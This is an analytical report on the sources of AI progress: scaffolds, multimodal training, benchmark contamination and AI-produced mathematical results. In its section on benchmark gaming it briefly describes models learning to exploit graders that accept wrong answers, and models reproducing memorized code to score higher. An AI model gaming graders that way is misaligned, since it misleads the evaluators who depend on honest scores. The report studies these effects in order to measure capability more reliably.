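The effect of a scaffold also depended on the model. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. But on GAIA, a test for general assistants, switching scaffolds helped some models and hurt others. Scaffold changes with mixed effects were about as common as those that helped nearly every model.

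To compare the importance of scaffolds and models, they fitted a statistical model of accuracy:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \beta \ln(\text{cost}) + \text{benchmark effect} + \text{model or scaffold effect}$$

Here a is an agent's accuracy on a benchmark. Cost and benchmark alone explained about 52% of the variation in the left-hand side of the equation, after a correction for the number of terms. Adding a separate effect for each scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than adding one for each model instead.

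This doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general. All 18 models were fairly recent and came from leading companies, and including GPT-2 would have made the choice of model look far more important. Better models also tend to cost more, so the cost term may account for part of their advantage. Most specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so their effects can fit that benchmark closely, while each model has a single effect across all benchmarks. A model that is excellent at programming but poor at browsing would look average.

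The finding about rankings doesn't depend on that calculation. On GAIA, any two models kept the same order in both scaffolds about 58% of the time, hardly better than chance. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, the models that did best in one scaffold tended to do worse than the others in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. Rankings on the science programming test SciCode were much more stable. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that testers use the scaffold customers will use to predict everyday performance, and try several scaffolds and take the best result to find the most a model can do.

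The results depend on the baseline, HAL's general scaffold, which already lets models search the web and run code. The specialist scaffolds would have looked much better against a baseline without tools. Designers may also have fitted them so closely to their benchmarks that they would do worse on other tasks. The data aren't enough to determine whether scaffolds have improved over time, or which of their parts (tools, memory, instructions or repeated attempts) produced the gains. Gundlach and colleagues call the study a first pass, and Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their direction.

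### Training a model inside its own scaffold

All these comparisons treat the scaffold as an addition to a finished model. But a company that makes both can train the model inside the scaffold with reinforcement learning. The model then attempts each training task with the scaffold's instructions, tools, error messages and memory files, so it learns how to use that particular scaffold, including which tool to try first and when to save a note. The company can also adjust the scaffold to suit the model.

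After such training, it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the tool's. Suppose the model's score drops by 15 points when testers move it to a plain scaffold. The score alone doesn't show why. The plain scaffold may lack a feature that the task requires, in which case the software contributed the 15 points. Or its commands may be unfamiliar to the model, in which case the model still has the ability and a little training with the new commands should restore its score.

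Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard when they ran in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic may benefit from developing its models and Claude Code together, but they say their data can't show this. The runs in Claude Code used only Claude models, so Claude Code may just be a good scaffold that would help other companies' models equally.

OpenAI also changes models and scaffolds together. It released GPT-6 Astra alongside an update to Codex, its programming agent, and reported that the combination completed tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as its predecessor. In Codex, Astra can also keep notes when its context fills up and search what it wrote earlier. Astra's abilities seem to carry over to other software. A research executive at the coding company Cognition says on OpenAI's launch page that the model improved testing in Cognition's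 own harness "right out of the box", though companies usually choose favorable quotes for launch pages.

If models become closely fitted to their makers' scaffolds, a new model could work worse in outside developers' software than the old one. Stolen software would also be worth less. Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March 2026, but if much of its value comes from its fit with Claude, people who run it with another model will get only part of the benefit.

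Training can also make parts of a scaffold unnecessary. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game *Pokémon FireRed* even with harnesses that gave them extra tools. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished the game with a minimal harness that showed it only the screen. Other parts have become more useful. In Anthropic's tests with the card game *Slay the Spire*, giving the model files for notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Opus 4.8's.

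## What does training on images, sound and video add?

Anthropic had to train Fable 5 on images as well as text before it could finish a game from the screen alone. People claim three benefits for such multimodal training. It lets a model attempt tasks that a text-only model can't, such as operating a computer through its screen. It may improve a model's reasoning even on problems that contain only text. And a model that can crop, enlarge or draw images while it works may solve visual problems better than one that reasons only in words.

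### How images become tokens

A language model turns every token into a list of numbers, so developers have to put images into the same form. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cuts each image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and converts each square into one such list, which the model processes alongside the words. It allows at most 1,536 squares per image. A photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels contains about 11,750, so it would have to shrink to 36% of its width and height. A street sign 100 pixels wide would then be 36 pixels wide, or about one square. Cropping the photo around the sign can help because many squares then cover the sign. Video usually goes in as a series of frames and sound as short slices.

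Most developers start with a trained language model and a vision encoder, a separate network that has already learned to summarize images. They add a layer that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use, then continue training on images and text together. Reusing trained parts saves a lot of work, but the two parts learned from different data and for different purposes. In native multimodal training, one model learns from text and images from the start. It may still use a ready-made encoder, as in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), though Wu and colleagues did without one.

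### Operating a computer

The best-known test of computer use is OSWorld, which gives a model a virtual Linux computer and a short task, such as duplicating two slides. Epoch AI found in a review that the best scores had risen from under 10% to almost 70%, close to the human score of 72%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent of any kind had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). Epoch AI judged about 10% of the tasks to be seriously flawed, so scores have little room left to rise. The size of the rise so far is uncertain because a July 2025 update changed most of the task instructions.

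A high score alone doesn't prove that a model interprets images well, because some of the tasks require little or no use of the screen. Epoch AI estimates that a model can do about 15% of the tasks with typed commands alone and another 30% mostly with scripts. A system limited to those tasks would score at most 45%, so at least 41 of Fable 5's 86 points must have come from tasks that depend heavily on the screen. Fable 5 also had no separate tool for running code and no text list of what was on the screen, though it could still have opened a terminal window and typed commands there.

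*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces 108 longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is to file an expense claim using evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report. Each task has about 27 intermediate results that earn partial credit.

| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – |
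| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The first two results come from the benchmark's creators in June 2026, and the rest come from the models' developers. Steel, a company that maintains a leaderboard for the test, notes that Anthropic modified tasks and grading for Fable 5.1 and OpenAI ran Astra on an offline subset. The safest comparison is therefore between OpenAI's two models. OpenAI reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

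Nobody seems to have measured how much of this progress came from better perception, better planning or reinforcement learning. The failures in *OSWorld 2.0* are indirect evidence. Agents could usually click and type correctly, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and submitted work without checking it. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to software, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort about equally between these methods and the visible interface, yet their partial scores were almost the same. Planning and memory therefore look like the main obstacles in mid-2026, and improvements in both probably explain much of the later gains on this test.

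Problems with vision and timing still caused some failures. In a booking task, an agent correctly located the close button on a moving pop-up, but the pop-up had moved by the time the agent clicked. Only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for the agents.

### Does learning from images improve reasoning about text?

The best evidence comes from comparing models trained on the same text, with and without images. Wu and colleagues did this at six model sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. Every model trained on 250 billion text tokens, and some also trained on up to 75 billion multimodal tokens. The average score on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed. The exception was spatial reasoning in text-only problems about mazes and maps, where the larger models did better if they had also trained on images, and the advantage grew with model size.

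The multimodal models also used up to 30% more training compute, which a developer could have used to train on more text. Wu and colleagues estimate that, at the highest proportion of images they tried, a multimodal model needs 16.9% more compute to match a text-only model's loss on text. By the same estimate, using 30% more compute to train on multimodal data improves text prediction about as much as using 11% more to train on text. Part of that benefit may come from the words that accompany the images.

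Tong and colleagues used raw video to test the effect of pictures without words. They trained models on 520 billion text tokens, either alone or with another 520 billion multimodal tokens. Adding video slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text, while adding captioned images slightly worsened it. They suspect the captions caused the decline, because captions read differently from ordinary prose. On a less familiar collection of notes, all the mixtures did worse relative to text-only training than they had on web text. The tests measured perplexity rather than reasoning, but the results give little reason to expect a large general benefit.

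*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) supports the spatial exception. It reports that removing a vision-related pattern from a model's internal activity harms its performance on spatial problems written in text but not on logical ones. The model apparently uses something it learned from images even when the problem contains no image.

Training on text seems to help models with images, sound and video more than training on those helps them with text. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles all four. Training it to reason on text alone gave it an average multimodal reasoning score 2 points higher than training it on audio-visual problems did, and used less compute. But the text training made its perception worse, so the paper recommends a smaller amount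 of audio-visual training afterward. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model had already had strong text training, reinforcement learning on problems with images mainly improved its perception.

At these sizes, models seem to learn most of their general reasoning from text, while training on images lets them interpret images and helps somewhat with spatial problems. The spatial advantage grew with model size, so frontier models, which are far larger, may benefit more.

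### Drawing and zooming

A model can also use images in its reasoning. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) cites an experiment with BAGEL-7B, an open model that can both read and produce images. One copy learned from solutions written in words, and another from solutions to the same problems that also included intermediate pictures.

| Test | Before training | Words only | Words and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
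| V* (small details in large photos) | 55.5% | 56.0% | 63.9% |
| BLINK-Jigsaw (finding a missing piece) | 67.3% | 68.7% | 73.3% |
| MMVP (telling similar images apart) | 70.3% | 76.3% | 82.7% |

Images helped on all three tests, while training with words alone did very little on the first two. Some of the extra gain could come from the large amount of computation used to produce images.

Zooming is harder to assess because a model can learn to see better while it learns to use the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* They trained two small Qwen models with a crop-and-zoom tool and tested each with and without the tool at 21 points during training. Any improvement in the tests without the tool can't come from better zooming.

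Most of the improvement appeared without the tool. Changes in the tool's advantage, added up over all of training, made up 30% of the total change in accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL, which had no previous training in zooming. They made up 22% for Qwen3-VL, which had already learned to zoom, but its advantage from the tool shrank because the model improved faster without it. When Ma and colleagues repeated the training with no tool, the models did about as well on tool-free tests as those trained with it.

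Zooming is still useful. Before the training, Qwen3-VL scored 61.2% with the tool and 53.0% without it. The reinforcement learning mostly taught the models to make fewer mistakes when the tool was available, and did little to help them solve problems they couldn't solve without it. Ma and colleagues examined 99 persistent errors that Qwen2.5-VL made despite zooming. The model cropped the wrong area in 52 of them and misread a good crop in 37. In the other 10, the detail was still too hard to make out.

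### How much of a visual test needs the image?

Someone who is asked the color of the bananas in a photo can guess "yellow" without looking. To measure how much such guessing contributes to the score on a multimodal test, testers run the test without its images and change nothing else. The resulting score is called a blind baseline. Recent tests differ greatly in how much of the original score remains without the images.

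| Test | Model | With images | Without images | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HumanVQA* (2026) | GPT-6 Luna | 88.4% | 54.3% | 61% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) | Average of 28 models | 35.5% | 21.0% | 59% |
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% | 12% |

Multiple-choice questions raise a model's blind score (its score without the images or videos) because it can pick the right option by luck. Luck also explains most of the blind passes on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, where GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three tries, but only 4 of them every time. Models rarely mention that necessary visual evidence is missing. They did so in only 9.2% of the blind answers on *Science Edge Evaluation*.

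A model may be able to answer the same question either by looking at the image or from general knowledge, so a blind score doesn't show that it ignores the images when it has them. The gap between its scores with and without images shows how many more questions it answers correctly with them. To find out where the blind score comes from, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) also tests models with the question hidden, and with both the question and the image hidden. If a model still beats chance when it sees only the answer options, the wording of the options must hint at the answer.

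An ordinary blind run, in which the model answers without the images, can miss shortcuts that a model could learn. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes training a blind model on the text of some of a test's questions, then testing it on the rest. This raised Qwen2-7B's blind score by 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench, two visual tests built from question templates. A developer that trains on similar questions could therefore report a large gain in visual ability even if the model had not improved at interpreting images.

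### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) look for easy problems that models get wrong, whereas most difficult benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve. They wrote 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. About 58% of the questions include an image. They kept only questions that at least one model had failed, then ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

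The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The stricter measure asks for correct answers in four tries at each of the four variants, or 16 in a row, and on that the five averaged 86%. If c of a model's six answers to a variant are correct, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all correct is

$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

and the score for the group is the product over its four variants. One mistake in six gives 5/15, so a single slip among the 24 answers cuts a group's score from 100% to 33%.

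GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. It got a question right at least once in four tries 97.9% of the time and in all four tries 97.5% of the time, so most of its errors were on about a dozen questions that it almost always failed. Other models were less consistent. Nobody gave one person 16 tries, so the exam doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. On the original question from each group, people were right 90.8% of the time on a single try, lower than the best models' scores on the full set.

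Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and the most common were misjudging positions or directions and miscounting objects. Since 58% of the questions had images, those questions were about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as the rest. By contrast, people did best on the candidate questions that tested vision and worst on those that tested mathematics and symbol manipulation.

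The table shows how the strict score changed with more reasoning and with newer models.

| Change | Mathematics and algorithms | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, low to high effort | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.5% → 98.3% | 73.9% → 90.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 70.8% → 83.3% | 30.5% → 62.4% |

More reasoning added 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision. If a model has misread the picture, further reasoning mostly builds on the same mistake. The newer models scored higher on vision even though their average number of reasoning tokens fell, from 382 to 204 for OpenAI's models and from 4,665 to 2,951 for Anthropic's. Their visual gains therefore came from changes to the models, not from inference scaling. The vision scores have margins of error of 8 to 13 points, so the improvement is clearer for Fable than for Astra.

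### Misreading the image or misreasoning about it

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 assign a cause to each kind of failure, and a second model agreed on 84% of them. A more direct way to find the cause is to give the model that failed a correct text description of the image and ask the question again.

Suppose a bar chart shows sales of 40 in the north, 55 in the east, 35 in the south and 70 in the west. A model is asked how much more the two best regions sold together than the other two. The correct answer is 125 − 75 = 50, but the model answers 40. Testers then replace the chart with the four numbers. If the model now answers 50, it probably misread the chart, perhaps taking the eastern bar for 45. If it still answers 40, it made a mistake in its reasoning.

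A single question can't show whether a model misread a chart or reasoned badly, because the model may correct itself on a second try anyway. Suppose a model gets 30 chart questions wrong. When retested on those questions, it gets 21 right with descriptions in place of the charts, and 6 right with the original charts. About 15 of the errors then come from misreading, 9 from reasoning and 6 from random slips.

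The description also mustn't do the reasoning for the model. A writer who knows the question might say that the west and the east sold the most, which solves half the problem. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) checks 500 descriptions and reports results separately for the 390 written without knowledge of the question and the 110 that needed repairs.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) applies a similar test to 1,806 factual questions about the subject of a picture. Naming the subject in words raised nearly every model's score by 10 to 20 points, whether the model was strong or weak. The strongest model still left out facts when given the name, so better image recognition alone wouldn't have given it a perfect score.

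## Do higher scores reflect better reasoning?

A model that reads charts more accurately, thinks for longer or uses better tools has improved, even if its core reasoning hasn't. But a score can also rise because the model, or the company testing it, has become better at one particular test. Developers and evaluators can detect this in several ways. In 2026 they also gained a much stronger kind of evidence when AI systems solved prominent research problems whose answers nobody knew.

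### Ways to score higher without reasoning better

The most familiar cause is contamination, which means that test questions or their answers were in the training data. Developers train on much of the public web, which may include the official solution to a contest problem and a dozen forum threads about it. Contamination is often accidental, and it doesn't have to be complete to help, since a model that has only loosely memorized which method worked already has an advantage.

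Training aimed at a benchmark's format can raise scores without any leaked answers. A developer can generate thousands of questions in the same style and train the model on them, so that it learns which kinds of answer are usually right. Learning such patterns raised Qwen2-7B's scores on visual tests with the images withheld.

Faulty graders distort scores in both directions. Models can learn to exploit a grader that accepts some wrong answers, which inflates their scores. Rejecting some correct answers lowers the scores of all models except those that happen to give the answers the grader accepts.

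Test conditions also affect scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 using OpenAI's own harness. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that it scored 62.7% under the benchmark's standard interface. If Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the standard interface, the harness accounts for just over half of Astra's 70-point lead. A larger token budget can also inflate a model's lead.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

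SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix without seeing the tests that will grade it. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

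OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. It selected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

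The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required details the description never mentioned. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function another name. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for features beyond those in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three.

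The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all of these would score about 84%, and the best models were already close to that. Above that score, the easiest way to gain points is to reproduce memorized code that the original programmers wrote.

GPT-5.2 seems to have done this. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the Django web framework had added the parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. This only roughly indicates the effect of contamination, because the model may have guessed some of the details, and memory may also have helped it with ordinary tasks.

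OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. All three had memorized some of the material. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from only the task's ID. GPT-5 could see the official fixes and might have leaked them, so another model checked the worst cases for leaks. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised each model's score.

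Epoch AI also labels the benchmark as flawed. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its scaffold for the test, the software around the models, in February 2026, so part of any rise in its data around that date may come from the upgrade.

### Fresh questions, variants and private tests

Writing new questions after a model's training cutoff is the obvious remedy, but it works well only until those questions become public and enter the next model's training data.

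Evaluators can also alter existing questions. Lowering the limit in the contest question about 1,729 from 17,290 to 12,103 leaves seven full cycles in the range instead of ten and changes the answer from 80 to 56. A model that found the repeating cycle will solve the new version easily, while one that remembered the answer will probably still give 80. Variants can't rule out format training, though, because a developer can also generate variants to train on.

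*Humanity's First Exam* uses consistency scoring, which gives full credit only for repeated correct answers to several variants of a question. Memorizing the answer to one variant in four would add almost nothing to the score.

Private tests stay useful longer than public ones. In its post on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommends them and cites GDPval as an example, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. In the meantime, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a public test on which it found fewer and milder cases of memorization. One weakness of private tests is that running them on a company's model normally requires sending the questions to that company's servers.

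We can estimate the size of the problem by changing the questions and measuring how far a score falls. ExploitBench, for example, tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it but, according to the company's blog, only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Old vulnerabilities usually have public write-ups, so memorization plausibly explains much of the drop.

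But the new version may also be harder. The best control would be an older model whose training ended before the original questions became public. If the new model scored 20 points lower on the new questions and the older model 15 points lower, difficulty would explain about 15 points of the new model's drop and contamination about 5. The 61-point fall on ExploitBench shows that the original score was a poor guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar software, but without such a comparison we can't tell why.

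### FrontierMath Tier 4

The fastest rise on a protected test came on FrontierMath Tier 4, the most difficult part of Epoch AI's collection of very hard math problems. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

Epoch AI keeps the problems private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI holds out the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the problems that OpenAI could see. The table shows how many problems in each group two earlier OpenAI models solved. The GPT-5 Pro figures, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, count problems solved in either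 of two runs.

| Model | Shared with OpenAI (28 problems) | Held out (20 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Both models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. On the easier tiers, though, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the rest. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant, so neither is good evidence of leakage.

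Anthropic's results are stronger evidence because the company had no such access. In OpenAI's own comparison, which Vellum reproduces, Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8% on the revised Tier 4 and Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%. These scores and Astra's are all consistent with a revised set of 41 problems, in which case Astra missed one, Fable 5 missed five and Opus 5 missed eleven. OpenAI's access therefore explains little of the rise from 5%.

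However, the test doesn't measure core reasoning as defined here. In Epoch AI's runs, the models could search the web and execute code, and Epoch AI considers it legitimate for them to look up mathematical papers. If a model solves a problem that its predecessor couldn't, the reason might be that it found the right theorem or had a bigger token budget.

### Problems that nobody had solved

No model can have memorized the answer to an open research problem, because no one knows it yet, while even the most carefully guarded test question has an answer its author knows. If a proof is written in the language Lean, a computer can check it. This removes most of the worry about faulty graders, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem.

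The choice of problem matters when judging whether a model reasons better. In an early example, OpenAI announced in May 2026 that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had thought that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold for searching through proof strategies.

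Mathematicians were impressed but thought the problem had been unusually vulnerable. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard argues that experts had made little progress probably because they believed the conjecture. She thinks they would have found a counterexample with existing tools if they had spent the same time looking for one. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that someone later got the same result from the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5, and complains that outsiders don't know how often OpenAI rewrote its prompt. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that the newer model makes such discoveries easier. In pass@k terms, the older model may have been able to find the result occasionally, and the newer one finds it more often.

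By October it was harder to argue that the models were mainly finding overlooked counterexamples. On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count only 78 counterexamples among them, while most of the others are general proofs. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By October 10 it had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen.

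In this October release, OpenAI also disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which means it got a publishable result on 9% of them and a full solution on 6%. Earlier announcements had left out the number of problems tried. In July, OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. As Willison (2026) pointed out, it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

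OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, each result cost about eleven times that, or roughly $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very cheap for a new theorem.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

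Later in October, models at two companies independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but the hypothesis held that no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method whose exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n once n is large enough, as n/log n does, for example.

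An internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. At the rough prices that Leech and colleagues use, those tokens would cost several hundred dollars. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. Anthropic's statement about the paper's origins doesn't mention any earlier failures or which tools the model had.

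Recall is an especially poor explanation of this result. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, notes that researchers had generally believed the hypothesis and that hundreds of papers assumed it, so a model that merely repeated what it had read would have said the hypothesis was true.

Trial and error with code is also an unlikely explanation, at least for OpenAI's version. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could ever hold an input that large, so the model couldn't have discovered the speed-up by timing programs. It needed a mathematical argument, although it may have used code to test individual steps. Szeider also found that the statement verified in Lean correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker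 bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

### Local smoothing

OpenAI announced its refutation on October 26, along with a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture says that waves can focus very strongly only for a short time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved it in two dimensions in 2019. An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension, which also settles the famous Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

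According to 杨, the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. That makes it harder to describe the model's work as fitting together known pieces, as Wood did in the unit distance case. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a Lean version the next day, and only then approached outside experts. This order suggests that Lean confirmed a finished argument and did not guide the search for it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

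### The attack on HAWK

People were more involved in the July attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers normally measure strength in bits, so halving it would reduce an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

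The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, at least a hundred times the estimate for an average result in OpenAI's October release. In one prompt that Willison quotes, the researcher tells the model "again" that they don't want low-hanging fruit and are looking for "genuinely hard findings". So a person was judging the model's ideas along the way and asking for better ones. That guidance was useful, but it was a much smaller contribution than supplying the attack would have been.

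### What the discoveries say about the sources of progress

Knowledge of existing mathematics may partly explain these results, but memorized answers, format training and a lenient grader can't. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper cites 92 works, including a 2024 paper by Andreas Björklund and Petteri Kaski which shows that two conjectures about the limits of computation can't both be true. Models probably need to know a great deal of recent mathematics to make such discoveries, whether they learned it in pretraining or looked it up.

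Elaborate scaffolds seem to be less important. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of its 372 results from a single prompt. At least one result was an exception. OpenAI says its proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that the proof needed far more than three hours of computation.

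All of these results involved long thinking, since even the ordinary ones took hours, so none of them directly measures core reasoning. To separate the model's contribution from that of the search, someone would have to give older models the same problems, prompts and number of tokens. If GPT-5.2 solved 3% of the 4,000 problems in three hours each, long search would explain much of the result. If it solved none, the newer model must have been able to use those hours in a way the older one couldn't.

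Even then, the newer model's advantage could come from its base model or from reinforcement learning. On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions.

### The 0.76 remark

Pachocki wrote that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-4's log-perplexity was about 0.91. The average probability (geometric mean) that a model gives to the correct next token therefore rose from about 40% to 47%.

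That small change compounds over a long text. Across 100 tokens, a difference of 0.15 per token makes the correct passage e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, times as probable. Something similar might happen in a long proof, where a model that is slightly better at each step is much more likely to reach the end. This is some reason to think the better base model helped.

But the association rests on a single model, which Pachocki doesn't name (Aubard, 2026, *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*). That model presumably also had OpenAI's latest reinforcement learning and a large token budget. Pachocki points out that written reasoning doesn't lower perplexity, so the measure leaves out the hours of thinking that went into the proofs. The measure is also based on OpenAI's own code, and predicting code is a different skill from proving theorems. Even so, Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity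 still tracks how models seem to perform in practice.

The unit-distance result is also evidence against a sharp threshold at 0.76. GPT-5.5's loss is close to GPT-4.5's 0.876, as Mowshowitz noted. If ChatGPT 5.5 could reproduce that result, a model with a loss well above 0.76 could already do important mathematics, at least when prompted by someone who knew the answer.

Pachocki also predicts further "transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70. Because he named that range in advance, it is a better test than a threshold identified after the fact, but no one can tell whether he was wrong unless he specifies which capabilities he means.

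## Which sources can keep delivering over the next year?

Giving a model a code interpreter raises its scores once, and they then level off. When a model thinks for longer, each doubling of tokens tends to add less than the one before. A gain compounds if it speeds up the work that produces the next gain, which may now be happening as AI systems help with AI research. Forecasts for 2027 depend heavily on which of these patterns each source follows.

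### Reinforcement learning after its catch-up

Reinforcement learning (RL) compute could grow very quickly because it started small. Reasoning training for o1 probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

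When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying RL compute by ten raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. From then on, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the company's whole training budget.

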